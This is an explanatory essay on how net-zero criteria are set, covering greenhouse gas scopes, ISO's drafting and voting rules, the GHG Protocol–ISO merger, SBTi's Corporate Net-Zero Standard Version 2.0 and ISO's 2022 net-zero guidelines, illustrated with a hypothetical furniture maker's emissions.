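# Moving Net-Zero Criteria from Private Initiatives into ISO Standards, and What It Suggests for AI Safety Commitments

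## Net-zero claims, carbon accounting and how ISO makes a standard

A corporate net-zero commitment is a company's promise about its own future greenhouse gas emissions. The company chooses the target, the date and the plan, so outsiders can judge the promise only against criteria that specify which emissions count, how deep the cuts must go, what the company may buy in place of cutting, and who checks the figures. Since 2015, many companies have looked to a private body, the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), for these criteria. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, issued net-zero guidelines in 2022 and put a draft standard to a vote in 2026. AI developers also set their own commitments, in published safety frameworks. Who should write the criteria is an open question for both kinds of commitment.

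It matters who writes the criteria because they leave a lot to judgement. Net Zero Climate's *Governing Climate Credibility*, a September 2026 review of five standard-setters that include ISO and SBTi, treats how such bodies govern themselves as critical to their credibility, legitimacy and effectiveness. Much of the judgement is in how basic terms are defined, which is easiest to see with numbers.

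### One company's emissions

A hypothetical furniture maker's activities cause 1,000 tonnes of emissions in 2025, measured in CO2-equivalent, which converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The company plans to cut the total to 80 tonnes by 2050.

| | Where the emissions come from | 2025 (tonnes) | 2050 plan (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | Gas boiler, delivery vans | 200 | 20 |
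| Scope 2 | Electricity from the grid | 100 | 0 |
| Scope 3 | Suppliers' timber, steel and foam; hauliers; disposal of old furniture | 700 | 60 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 80 |

Scope 1 covers emissions from sources that the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat, cooling, steam or compressed air that it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions that result from the company's activities but come from sources it doesn't own or control, both upstream among suppliers and downstream among customers. ISO's *Net zero aligned organizations* (2026), the draft of the net-zero standard ISO 14060, places emissions from producing the power station's fuel and those that correspond to grid losses in Scope 3 rather than Scope 2. A furniture maker with total emissions of 1,000 tonnes, 700 of them in Scope 3, would publish a footprint of 300 tonnes if it reported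 only Scopes 1 and 2.

The company could claim either carbon neutrality or organizational net zero, which is more demanding. A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of CO2-equivalent that a project has avoided, reduced or removed, usually outside the buyer's operations. If the furniture maker buys and retires 1,000 credits for 2025, it can claim carbon neutrality for that year while still emitting 1,000 tonnes. To claim net zero, it must first cut emissions across its whole value chain to a residual level, here 80 tonnes, and then balance those 80 tonnes with carbon dioxide removals, which take CO2 out of the atmosphere and store it.

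Under the draft, the furniture maker could not use credits in place of cutting its emissions from 1,000 tonnes to 80, but it could use them to cover the last 80 tonnes, provided that they represent removals of sufficient quality. ISO's guide to the public consultation on the draft slightly oversimplifies this when it says that carbon neutrality allows the use of credits and net zero does not.

Residual emissions are those that remain after all technically and economically feasible cuts, so whoever writes the feasibility test, especially its economic part, decides a large part of what "net zero" means. If the furniture maker convinces its checkers that low-carbon steel and foam will stay too expensive, and that 300 tonnes are therefore residual, it can reach net zero with 300 tonnes of removals. Its yearly emissions would then be 220 tonnes higher than the stricter reading would have allowed.

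Warming depends on cumulative emissions, so a company's emissions on the way to net zero matter as well as its final level. A net-zero pathway is a year-by-year emissions trajectory that leads to net zero, and an emissions budget is the total that the company may emit between its base year and its target year. If the furniture maker's Scope 1 emissions fall in a straight line from 200 tonnes in 2025 to 20 in 2050, they add up to 2,860 tonnes over those 26 years. If they stay at 200 tonnes through 2040 and then fall steeply to 20 by 2050, they add up to 4,210 tonnes, almost 50% more. Both plans would meet a criterion that covers only 2050 emissions, but the second would exceed a budget of 2,860 tonnes.

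### Checking the past and checking the future

The furniture maker has published two statements, one about 2025 and one about 2050. An outsider can verify the 2025 figure by checking gas bills, meter readings and suppliers' data. In ISO's usage, verification means checking that a statement about the past is materially correct. An outsider can only validate the 2050 figure, which means checking whether the assumptions, limitations and methods behind a statement about the future are reasonable. A validator might check, for instance, whether the plan relies on electric vans with a range that manufacturers already offer. A company can miss a validated target even if the validation was done correctly.

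In a first-party check, a company examines itself. In a second-party check, someone with an interest in the company, such as a customer, examines it, and in a third-party check, an independent body does. A national accreditation organization can formally recognize a checking body as competent and impartial, and ISO's guide acknowledges that stakeholders are more likely to believe an accredited third party. However, ISO's neutrality principle bars an International Standard from prescribing any one of the three types. The draft of ISO 14060 therefore requires validation and verification but lets a company carry them out itself. Regulators can add a requirement for third-party checks.

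### From proposal to published standard

ISO had 177 member bodies in May 2026, one per country. According to ISO, each national body forms committees from industry, government, academia and civil society to work out a national position, and nominates experts to the international working groups that draft standards. Each country has one vote. A company, campaign group or private citizen who wants a draft changed normally sends comments to the national body, which decides what to pass on.

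The detailed rules stand in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which ISO/IEC (2026) publish jointly; the IEC is ISO's sister organization for electrical standards. For every technical committee a national body declares itself a participating member (P-member), with a duty to vote and contribute, or an observing member (O-member), or stays out. The experts whom P-members send to a working group act in a personal capacity there, so the people who write the text and the national bodies that vote on it are formally separate. Outside organizations with liaison status can send people to the drafting table too, but they have no vote. A text then moves through these stages:

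1. **Proposal.** Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the new project, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must commit experts to it.
2. **Working draft.** The working group writes and rewrites until its members reach consensus.
3. **Committee draft (CD).** The committee's members comment for eight to sixteen weeks. This is the main chance for national bodies to change the technical content, and the committee must respond to every comment.
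4. **Draft International Standard (DIS).** All national bodies vote over twelve weeks, including those that took no part in the committee. National bodies can collect comments from the public for this ballot.
5. **Final draft (FDIS).** National bodies vote again, over six weeks, on a text that no longer admits technical changes. A committee can skip this stage if the DIS passed and needs no technical change.
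6. **Publication.** ISO corrects remaining errors and issues the standard within six weeks.

The Directives define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but may proceed if that fails, and the objectors can appeal. A determined minority therefore cannot veto a standard, and much depends on the chair's judgment.

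The voting thresholds are stricter than most summaries suggest. A DIS or an FDIS passes only if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. ISO (2026) shortens this in its monthly bulletin to approval by at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, which leaves out the P-member test. That test lets the countries that worked on a draft block it even when the wider membership supports it. Say that 40 P-members and 20 other national bodies vote. If the P-members split 26 to 14 and all the others vote yes, 77% of the votes are in favour and the draft meets the bulletin's rule, but it still fails because only 65% of the P-members supported it.

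These details come from the 2026 edition of the Directives. In a letter of 1 May, ISO (2026) told its committees that the edition would take effect on 5 October and that they should apply the earlier rules until then. The vote on the draft of ISO 14060 closed on 9 September, so it fell under the earlier rules. A briefing from the Japanese Standards Association (JSA) gives the same two thresholds for those rules. The time limit did change, and ISO now automatically cancels any project that has not reached the final-draft stage within 36 months, with a single extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard.

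### What the label on a document means

ISO also publishes some documents that haven't gone through that process. An International Workshop Agreement (IWA) is written in open workshops, outside the technical committees. The participants decide on the content, and ISO publishes the result without a vote of national bodies unless somebody appeals. An IWA is quick to produce, but ISO reviews it after three years and must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it after six years at most. ISO's 2022 net-zero guidelines are an IWA, so they reach that limit in 2028. The draft of ISO 14060 grew out of them.

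The term "publicly available specification" (PAS) covers two kinds of document. National standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, issue their own, each backed by one country's standards body and without an international ballot. ISO also publishes PASs when a committee sees an urgent market need. An ISO PAS needs a simple majority of the P-members voting, rather than the double threshold that applies only to International Standards, and several competing specifications on the same subject may coexist.

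In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A company conforms if it meets every applicable "shall", even if it ignores every "should". One clause in the draft of ISO 14060 uses both. Companies *shall* give priority to cutting emissions within their own inventory over other climate action. When they prepare to balance their remaining emissions, they *should* prefer removals within their own boundary to removals elsewhere, where feasible. A furniture maker that bought all its removals from a distant forest project could therefore still satisfy the clause. Negotiators who cannot agree on a requirement can often agree on a recommendation, so the number of "shalls" is a guide to how strict a standard is.

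Conformity itself is voluntary until a law or a contract makes it binding.

### Carbon accounting as the earlier case

Private climate criteria have entered ISO before. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol) is a joint initiative of the World Resources Institute, a research organization, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association. It wrote the corporate accounting standard that introduced the three scopes, whose current edition dates from 2004. ISO later published its own standard for the same task, ISO 14064-1, whose current edition dates from 2018. The two standards overlap heavily but group emissions differently. ISO 14064-1 has six categories, of which the first two match Scopes 1 and 2 and the other four together make up Scope 3.

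The private standard remained in use alongside the formal one. According to the two bodies (GHG Protocol, 2025), governments wrote ISO's family of greenhouse gas standards into legislation, while the leading disclosure initiatives relied on the GHG Protocol. GHG Protocol acknowledges that this split added complexity for companies and made emissions figures harder to compare.

On 9 September 2025, the two organizations announced that they would merge their portfolios into standards that carry both names. The work has three parts.

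| Strand | What goes in | Who drafts | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate footprints | GHG Protocol's standards on Scopes 1, 2 and 3 and on market instruments; ISO 14064-1 | GHG Protocol's working groups, with ISO experts added | Public consultation planned for the second quarter of 2027, publication for the fourth quarter of 2028 |
| Product footprints | Both bodies' existing product standards, as the basis for a new one | A new joint working group | Call for experts opened in autumn 2025 |
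| Projects | Both bodies' rules for individual emission-reduction projects | Experts from both bodies | Alignment work began in autumn 2025 |

The joint work does not cover GHG Protocol's guidance on land use and removals, though either side can propose adopting further documents later. This is an awkward gap for net zero, because the final balance depends on counting removals properly.

ISO and GHG Protocol remain more separate than their announcement suggests. Each keeps full authority over its own standards and decides for itself whether to adopt a joint draft, so a common text must be approved twice, under different rules. GHG Protocol leads on the corporate suite. ISO's experts join its technical working groups, and ISO has a non-voting seat on its Independent Standards Board, alongside SBTi and other observers. ISO's process still includes 73 participating members and more than 50 liaison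 organizations. If the two organizations disagree, a small coordination group from their secretariats is meant to resolve the disagreement, but GHG Protocol describes no procedure for breaking a deadlock. Each organization also decides how to make the joint standards available, so their prices can differ. GHG Protocol plans to keep the standards free for non-commercial use.

In December 2025, GHG Protocol (2025) still expected to release a complete draft of its revised corporate standard for consultation in mid-2026. That draft did not appear, and on 29 July 2026, as ESG Dive reported, GHG Protocol and ISO instead announced a single consolidated corporate standard. GHG Protocol attributes the new timetable, which both governance bodies approved, to the work of harmonizing with ISO. Joining a formal standards body has thus delayed the private body's public draft by about a year, but companies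 will get one consultation and eventually one standard.

The requirements may become stricter. KPMG's list of possible changes includes disclosure of all Scope 3 categories above a minimum threshold and wider reporting on market instruments and the consequences of climate action. It advises companies to keep reporting under the current standards for now. Compatibility is still some way off. Sergio Mujica, ISO's secretary general, said at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026 that the solutions of ISO, GHG Protocol and others are "not necessarily fully interoperable or compatible" (Sustainability Online, *ISO's Sergio Mujica on the role of international standards*, 2026).

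The accounting case is an encouraging but limited precedent for net-zero criteria. It shows that a private text can survive alongside a formal rival for many years, and that its authors can continue drafting when the two are finally combined. But an accounting standard only settles how the furniture maker calculates its 1,000 tonnes of emissions. Companies and governments have far more to lose over whether it must cut them to 80, and by when, so cooperation on accounting is weak evidence that they would cooperate on targets.

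Meanwhile, the draft of ISO 14060 already brings in private text by reference. It lists GHG Protocol's corporate standard, Scope 2 guidance and Scope 3 standard as normative references alongside ISO 14064-1, and a company may prepare its inventory under either set. If ISO publishes the draft in this form, some requirements of an International Standard will come from documents that GHG Protocol wrote under its own governance, although national bodies will have voted only on the reference to them.

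## The Science Based Targets initiative as criteria-setter and validator

To set net-zero targets, companies already use a private standard from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2.0 published*, a briefing from the law firm Slaughter and May, describes this standard as the general benchmark for a credible net-zero commitment among companies, investors and civil society. No treaty or law gave SBTi that position.

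Non-profits and a UN body founded SBTi. *More Business Action Needed for 2°C Goal* (2015), a notice from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), says that four partners launched a campaign on 20 May 2015 to recruit 100 companies by the end of that year. The partners were CDP, which collects environmental data from companies; the UN Global Compact, the UN's network for responsible business; the conservation organization WWF; and the World Resources Institute, which also co-wrote the GHG Protocol. SBTi's *About us* lists a fifth founder, the We Mean Business Coalition, an alliance of non-profits that work with companies on climate. More than 11,000 companies now have validated targets.

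SBTi both writes the criteria and, through a subsidiary, checks companies' targets against them.

### From registration to a validated target

The steps below come from SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0*, which SBTi published on 11 June 2026 and will start using for validations on 1 February 2027.

1. The company registers. SBTi confirms that it is eligible and puts it in one of two size categories. Most companies that extract or produce fossil fuels can go no further, because SBTi has not finished a method for them.
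2. The company's board approves the targets and accepts accountability for them.
3. The company compiles an emissions inventory under the GHG Protocol for the most recent year with complete data. A larger company must also hire an accredited third party to check it, at least to the level of "limited assurance", the lighter of the two usual levels.
4. The company picks a calculation method for each scope, sets five-year targets and writes a plan for meeting them.
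5. A validation body that SBTi recognizes checks the submission against the criteria.
6. The company publishes its targets in its next reporting cycle, and SBTi displays them on a public dashboard.
7. The company reports progress every year, undergoes an assessment at the end of the five years and sets new targets.

Under the older Version 1, companies have had 24 months to complete validation after announcing that they intend to set a target, according to edie's *SBTi forms target validation services subsidiary as corporate demand grows*.

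Step 5 is only validation, so neither SBTi nor the validation body verifies the emissions data. If the furniture maker has undercounted its suppliers' emissions and its own auditor misses the error, SBTi will approve a target that starts from the wrong number.

### Two ways to calculate a target

The simpler method asks every company for a straight-line cut in absolute emissions, from the base year down to the residual level in 2050 or earlier. For the furniture maker's Scope 1 emissions, which stand at 200 tonnes in 2025 and should reach 20 in 2050, the sum is:

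yearly cut = (200 − 20) ÷ 25 = 7.2 tonnes

Over five years, that comes to 36 tonnes, so the 2030 target is 164 tonnes, a cut of 18%. A competitor with the same residual share would have to cut by the same percentage, even if it had already replaced its boilers. Version 1 instead set a fixed minimum annual cut for Scopes 1 and 2, which was 4.2% of base-year emissions for most of the time that version was in use. At that rate, the furniture maker would have to reach 158 tonnes by 2030.

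Version 2.0 redraws the line from a new base year in every cycle. Suppose the furniture maker still emits 200 tonnes a year in 2030. Its new line is steeper, falling by 9 tonnes each year, and the company can still reach 20 tonnes in 2050. But by then it will have emitted 3,310 tonnes in total rather than 2,860, and no later target requires it to make up the extra 450.

In its first consultation draft, SBTi considered a "budget-conserving" method that would have tightened a company's targets to make up for past overshoot. SBTi's *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026), which explains the choices behind Version 2.0, records that 47% of respondents preferred the straight-line method and 31% the budget method, which many found too complex and too dependent on historical data. SBTi's own analysis also found that using a recent base year removes much of the difference in ambition between the two.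 That may be true for companies that stay near their line, but the furniture maker's 450 tonnes show that the difference returns when a company misses its targets.

The other main method, the Sectoral Decarbonization Approach, sets targets for emissions per unit of output. It suits industries such as steel and cement, for which researchers have modelled a pathway for the whole sector. Companies start at different levels and converge on the same low one. Suppose a cement sector averages 0.6 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement, must reach 0.1 by 2050 and should be at 0.5 by 2030, which closes a fifth of the gap. In the simplest version of the method, each company closes a fifth of its own gap by 2030. A producer at the average goes from 0.6 to 0.5, while a dirtier one at 0.8 has to make a larger cut, to 0.66.

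This is fairer to companies that have already invested in cleaner plants, but an intensity target doesn't cap total emissions. If the average producer's output grows by 30% by 2030, in step with its sector, the producer can meet its intensity target of 0.5 exactly while its total emissions rise by 8%.

### A charity that owns its validator

Until 2023, SBTi was a partnership of its founders with no legal existence of its own, and it both wrote the criteria and approved the targets. Companies paid it for validation, which gave it a reason to write criteria they could pass. Trellis' *Science Based Targets initiative unveils major revamp* reported that this arrangement had led to allegations of conflicts of interest, alongside complaints about loose rules on base years and a bias towards richer countries.

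In September 2023, SBTi announced a reorganization in *Corporate climate action gets a boost with upgrade to target validation* (2023). It incorporated in the United Kingdom with its own board of trustees and, as The Independent reported, obtained charitable status that year. The charity writes the standards, and a subsidiary, SBTi Services Limited, sells validation. SBTi described this split as recognized best practice for assurance bodies and said it was meant to protect impartiality and expand capacity. SBTi also appointed an independent Technical Council, which must approve every standard before the trustees adopt it.

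The split assigned criteria-setting and validation to separate organizations, but the charity that sets the criteria fully owns the subsidiary that validates targets, so it still has a financial interest in how many companies apply. Version 2.0 refers throughout to "an SBTi-recognized validation body", wording that would allow for outside validators.

### The 2024 dispute over carbon credits

The Technical Council's role came under strain within months. SBTi's criteria did not let companies count carbon credits as emission cuts. On 9 April 2024 the board of trustees announced that SBTi had decided to extend the use of "environmental attribute certificates" for abating Scope 3 emissions, and promised draft rules by July. The board used the term for both carbon credits and certificates for things like renewable electricity and low-carbon materials. Under such rules, the furniture maker might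 have bought credits from a forest project instead of getting its steel and foam suppliers to cut part of their 700 tonnes.

SBTi employees wrote to the management, objecting that the board had acted without consulting them. They asked the board to withdraw the statement and called on the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, and the trustees who had backed it to resign. Campaign groups and some of SBTi's outside advisers also objected. They argued that many credits represent smaller emissions reductions than their sellers claim, and that a company that can buy credits has less reason to change its supply chain. They also objected that the board had announced a conclusion before the research, consultation and Technical Council vote that were supposed to produce one. Supporters of the statement replied that many companies have little control over their suppliers' emissions, and that credits would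 send money to climate projects in poorer countries.

On 12 April the board clarified that the existing standards had not changed and that any revision would follow the normal procedure. In July Amaral announced that he would step down for personal reasons. At the end of that month SBTi published a review of the evidence on carbon credits, which found that various types of credit had failed to deliver the promised reductions.

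SBTi settled the question in Version 2.0, this time following the prescribed order. The Technical Council approved the text on 8 May 2026 and the trustees adopted it on 21 May, according to SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026). Companies still cannot use carbon credits to meet their targets. If they miss a target, SBTi recommends that they buy removals, but these do not count towards progress either.

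The critics won less on the other certificates. Where a company cannot cut emissions at the source, Version 2.0 lets it support its targets with certificates for the same type of activity. The furniture maker could pay for a certificate representing a tonne of low-carbon steel while the steel goes to another buyer. It must report such purchases separately from its physical inventory, and may claim only that it contributed to cleaning up the steel system. In *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, a review for the research group NewClimate Institute, Hans and Mooldijk (2026) point out that SBTi's own evidence review of March 2025 found limited consensus on whether such certificates can substantiate claims about emissions at all.

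### What Version 2.0 requires

Version 2.0 divides companies into two categories. Category A includes any company with a turnover of at least €450 million or at least 1,000 employees. In high-income countries, it also includes companies whose Scope 1 and 2 emissions reach 10,000 tonnes, and those that meet two of three lower thresholds: €50 million in turnover, a balance sheet of €25 million, and 250 employees. All other companies are in Category B and face lighter requirements.

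The difference is large for a company like the furniture maker. With 120 employees and a turnover of €20 million, it would fall in Category B, where companies need not set a Scope 3 target. SBTi could then validate its targets even though they cover only 300 of its 1,000 tonnes of emissions.

| | Who must set five-year targets | Options | Long-term target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | All companies, for all emissions | Straight-line cut; sector intensity; asset transition | Compulsory with the intensity and asset options, otherwise optional |
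| Scope 2 | All companies, for all emissions | Straight-line cut; rising share of low-carbon electricity | Optional |
| Scope 3 | Category A, for each category that makes up 5% or more of Scope 3 | Straight-line cut; rising share of suppliers or customers on a net-zero course; targets for particular categories or activities | Optional |

SBTi designed the new asset transition option for companies whose emissions fall in steps. If the furniture maker's boiler will last until 2033, a straight-line reduction target makes little sense for the company. Under this option, it commits to a schedule for retiring its boiler and vans, with milestones or a carbon budget that SBTi derives from scientific pathways. It also publishes its transition plan at validation.

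For Scope 2, low-carbon electricity includes nuclear power. Companies must generally buy it from a grid region that can deliver it to their sites, and from plants no more than 15 years old. Category A companies that expect their electricity use to grow by more than 20% a year cannot rely on a rising low-carbon share alone and must set an emissions target, because their emissions can rise even as that share increases.

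The supplier option in Scope 3 is the least directly tied to emissions. A company can promise that a growing share of its direct suppliers, measured by spending or by emissions, will set science-based targets and later make progress on them. In the early stages, the furniture maker's steel supplier could count toward that promise by setting a target, before it has cut any emissions.

Companies can leave some Scope 3 emissions, such as those from employees' commuting, out of their five-year targets if they disclose and justify the exclusion.

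**The net-zero target.** Despite its title, Version 2.0 of the standard lets a company obtain validation without committing to reach net zero. Hans and Mooldijk list this as a change from Version 1, which required a net-zero target. SBTi responds that companies could already have near-term targets alone validated under a separate set of criteria, and that Version 2.0 replaces both Version 1 and those criteria. Both descriptions are accurate. A company that chooses a net-zero target must cover all three scopes, even if it is in Category B, and neutralize its residual emissions with removals.

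SBTi's first draft was stricter, requiring companies to commit publicly to net zero before validation. In the second consultation, 86% of respondents supported public disclosure of a net-zero ambition. SBTi dropped the idea because its lawyers warned that an ambition without a plan could expose companies to greenwashing claims, and because it didn't want to deter companies.

Every company must now have a transition plan. It sets out the actions that should achieve the company's targets, indicative actions for the following five years, and the assumptions they depend on, such as a new grid connection or a subsidy. The board approves the plan, and Category A companies publish it within 15 months of validation. The validation body checks that the plan exists and contains the required elements, but doesn't judge whether it is feasible.

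Version 1 had no standard way to check whether companies met their targets. Version 2.0 adds an end-of-cycle assessment. At the end of the five-year cycle, a company assesses its own progress, a third party checks the figures if the company is in Category A, and a validation body then reviews the result. SBTi first called this a "performance assessment" and changed the name partly to avoid overstating the validator's role.

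Companies pursue their targets on a "best efforts" basis. A company that misses a target can set new ones and stay in the scheme if it has used the means within its control and reports the obstacles it faced. SBTi intends to add minimum progress criteria in a later assurance manual. Until that manual appears, nobody can tell how badly a company would have to fail before SBTi refused to renew its validation.

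**Ongoing emissions.** Companies can use carbon credits in a voluntary programme for emissions they have yet to cut. SBTi recognizes three levels of contribution. The last column applies them to the furniture maker, assuming it emits 1,000 tonnes a year for five years.

| Level | Share of emissions covered | What the company contributes | Furniture maker, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 1% | Verified mitigation of the same volume, or a budget at a price it chooses | 50 tonnes |
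| Advanced | All of Scopes 1 and 2, and at least 10% of the total | Verified mitigation of the same volume, or $20 a tonne | 1,500 tonnes or $30,000 |
| Leadership | 100% (Category B: as for Advanced) | A budget of $80 a tonne, which must pay for verified mitigation of the same volume; the rest goes to other climate action | 5,000 tonnes and $400,000 (Category B: 1,500 tonnes and $120,000) |

None of this reduces the company's reported emissions or counts towards its targets. From 2035, Category A companies are to support removals equal to 1% of their emissions, rising to 100% by their net-zero year. SBTi calls that requirement illustrative and will review it in Version 3.

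The two versions will overlap for about a year. The standard keeps Version 1 open until the end of 2027, but the *Main Changes Document* and *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (Watson, 2026), the announcement by SBTi's head of corporate standards, both give 31 January 2028.

### Flexibility against comparability

Hans and Mooldijk call Version 2.0 a mature framework and welcome several of its additions, including the transition plan. They object mainly to the number of options. Two similar companies in one sector can now choose different methods for each scope, and if SBTi validates both, outsiders will struggle to tell which company promised more. They also know of little empirical evidence that supplier and customer targets reduce emissions. They fear that SBTi will mobilize companies at every level of ambition and stop distinguishing the leaders.

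In their example, SBTi validated the targets of both H&M Group and the ultra-fast fashion company Shein. H&M backs its target, a 56% cut in emissions by 2030, with a commitment to renewable electricity across its whole supply chain, and has published detailed data on its suppliers' energy use. Shein has committed to renewable energy only in its own operations, although its value chain accounts for 95% of its emissions. Its target would allow its 2030 emissions to be more than double those of 2021.

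The Shein case shows that a pass-or-fail label hid large differences before the new options existed. SBTi validated Shein under Version 1.3, so the case is not evidence of what those options do. Version 2.0 could make one part of the problem worse, because all companies are to measure from their most recent representative year, and growth before that year does not count against them. But companies must now publish their method, their coverage and the emissions they project for the target year, so a reader who looks past the label would find a planned doubling more easily.

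SBTi bases its case for flexibility on what companies told it about meeting their targets. In the foreword to Version 2.0, its chair, Francesco Starace, writes that companies set targets in good faith and then ran into suppliers they could not control, technologies not yet available at scale, and investment cycles that did not fit the target period. Some of the changes address these problems well. For example, the old rule required a near-term target to cover 67% of Scope 3 emissions, which let companies pick the easiest two-thirds. According to SBTi's analysis, the new 5% rule covers more than 90% of Scope 3 emissions on average, before the optional exclusions.

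Other changes owe more to the risk that companies would leave. SBTi's second draft would have required large electricity users to match their consumption with low-carbon generation hour by hour, starting at 50% in 2030. Hans and Mooldijk regard this as essential for cleaning up grids. More than two-thirds of the respondents who commented on it raised concerns, mostly about cost and missing tools, and academia was the only group with a net preference for any of the proposed timetables. SBTi kept hourly matching as a reporting requirement and an optional award. It also moved the start of compulsory removals from 2030 to 2035, after 45% of the companies that would have to set targets said the earlier date would reduce or end their interest in validation. Three-quarters of the survey responses in both consultations came from industry. SBTi cannot make companies apply, so a threat to stay away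 influences its decisions even when the technical case for a rule is good.

The dispute over one of the most contested options is about how SBTi will apply it. Hans and Mooldijk warn that some companies may exclude all emissions from the use of their products, which for a carmaker would be most of its footprint. SBTi describes the same clause as a tightly constrained exception, for which a company must show that no other option can reasonably apply, obtain SBTi's approval, set a long-term target for those emissions and report on them every year. SBTi had not yet released the procedure for granting exceptions when it published the standard.

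Several other texts that will determine how far validations differ in practice were also still pending. SBTi's *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Is Here* (2026) scheduled the interpretation guidance and the policy on renewing targets for the fourth quarter of 2026, and the rules on what companies may claim for early 2027 at the soonest. Hans and Mooldijk suggest using the stricter sector standards now in preparation, or a separate "Gold" validation, to identify the companies that do more than the minimum.

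## The 2022 ISO net-zero guidelines (IWA 42)

SBTi was one of many bodies that set criteria for corporate net-zero promises in the early 2020s, and those criteria differed. Some voluntary schemes counted only the emissions under a company's direct control. Under such a scheme, the furniture maker could have reached net zero by dealing with the 200 tonnes from its boiler and vans, whereas a scheme that covered the whole value chain would have held it to all 1,000. Customers would have seen the same net-zero claim under either scheme. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the UN High-Level Expert Group in 2022 partly because of this "proliferation of criteria and benchmarks", according to the terms of reference in the group's report, *Integrity Matters* (2022). The group noted that a third of the world's largest listed companies had made net-zero commitments, but only half of those showed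 how the target fitted into their corporate strategy.

A UN-backed campaign, Race to Zero, had already tried to make the schemes consistent. It recruits companies, cities, investors and universities through partner organizations and sets minimum criteria for them all. In 2022 it had more than 7,000 companies, 540 financial institutions and 1,100 cities, according to ESG Today's *UN’s Race to Zero Campaign Toughens Criteria for Company and Financial Institution*. Under Race to Zero's *Starting Line and Leadership Practices 3.0* (2022), an independent group of experts reviews the partners, and each partner is responsible for its own members. The campaign's original criteria, which the UNFCCC published, were to pledge, plan, proceed and publish. The June 2022 revision added "persuade", which requires members to align their lobbying with the climate goal.

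A campaign can set terms only for those who join it, but ISO, which then had 165 national members, could also present a text to governments and regulators.

### Three months of workshops

On 4 November 2021, at the COP26 climate conference, ISO, Race to Zero and the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced a joint project called Our 2050 World. According to BSI's *COP26* (2021), the project was meant to make net-zero targets, measurement and reporting consistent, and to carry out ISO members' September 2021 commitment to apply climate science in their standards.

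The partners chose an International Workshop Agreement, which is quick to produce. BSI hosted the workshops, and after three months of drafting, the participants approved the text at an online session in September 2022.

The usual figure for participation is a little generous. The University of Oxford (2022) wrote that more than 1,200 experts from 100 countries "came together" to develop the text, but according to BSI's catalogue entry, 1,200 organizations and individuals *registered* to take part. It is unclear how many of them contributed. Kaya Axelsson of Oxford Net Zero, a technical author of the guidelines, told Net Zero Climate that the drafters worked through 4,000 comments from scientists, industry, civil society and others.

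ISO launched the guidelines at COP27 in Egypt on 11 November 2022. They are free to download from ISO's catalogue page, *IWA 42:2022* (2022), while the draft of the standard that is to replace them costs 67 Swiss francs.

### What the guidelines recommend

ISO's *Net Zero Guidelines* (2022) define net zero as a condition in which human-led removals balance human-caused residual emissions over a stated period and within stated boundaries. The definition covers all greenhouse gases, and a company's target should include its scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions.

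Residual emissions are those that remain after "all possible actions", which a note explains as whatever is technically and scientifically feasible. This test does not include cost, so the furniture maker could not count 300 tonnes as residual on the grounds that low-carbon steel and foam are expensive. If those materials can be made, it should buy them. Another note adds that residual emissions cannot generally exceed 5% to 10% of the baseline, which for this company would be 50 to 100 tonnes, so its plan for 80 would pass. However, the guidelines' table of sector targets sets a cut of only 72% by 2050 for forestry, land use and agriculture, which leaves 28%.

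**Dates.** Under the guidelines, every organization should reach net zero as soon as possible and by 2050 at the latest. It should also set interim targets every two to five years, with separate targets for each scope. The guidelines give two benchmarks for these targets, one stricter than the other. The first is to halve emissions every decade, if possible. Starting from 1,000 tonnes in 2025, the furniture maker would be at about 707 tonnes in 2030 and 177 in 2050, so it would have to cut faster to reach 80. The second is a fair share of a 50% global cut between 2018 and 2030. If the company also emitted 1,000 tonnes in 2018, and its fair share is the global average, it would have to reach 500 tonnes by 2030.

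**Credits.** A company should not use offsets to meet interim targets. At net zero, it should balance its residual emissions only with removals, either its own or ones it pays for through credits. Until then it should not claim net zero, even if it has bought credits for every tonne it emits, though it may be able to claim carbon neutrality. The removals also have to last. If a forest that stores the furniture maker's 80 tonnes burns down, the company is not net zero again until it replaces the lost removals.

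**Equity.** Large organizations and those in developed countries should aim to reach net zero before 2050, possibly well before. To work out its fair share, a company should consider its resources, its past emissions, the past emissions of its sector and the places where it operates, and how well off those places are. ISO gives no formula for weighing these factors, so two competitors could apply them in good faith and arrive at different dates. The only safeguard is that each should report how it decided.

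**Advice to rule-writers.** The most unusual feature of the guidelines is that they also address "governance organizations", a term that covers governments, regulators and voluntary initiatives such as SBTi and Race to Zero. The guidelines advise these bodies to start with the largest organizations and emitters when they regulate net zero. They also advise them to require absolute reduction targets, detailed plans and yearly third-party verification of emissions, while taking account of what smaller organizations can manage. (The draft of ISO 14060 can't go this far because ISO's neutrality principle applies to it.) The guidelines also recommend criteria that match removals to emissions, so that a company balances CO2 from fossil fuels with permanent geological storage rather than with trees.

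### Old ideas with less force behind them

Little of this was new. A note in the guidelines links the 2050 limit to Race to Zero's criteria. The 2030 yardstick also comes almost word for word from Race to Zero, which asks for an interim target that reflects "maximum effort" towards a fair share of a 50% global cut. The one change ISO's participants made was to apply the 50% cut to all greenhouse gases instead of just CO2, which is harder to achieve.

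The advice on lobbying resembles the campaign's "persuade" criterion, and the section on empowering others resembles one of its optional "leadership practices". The percentages in the sector table come from SBTi's first net-zero standard, and the three scopes come from the GHG Protocol. The guidelines refer readers to the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, another private body, on the quality of credits.

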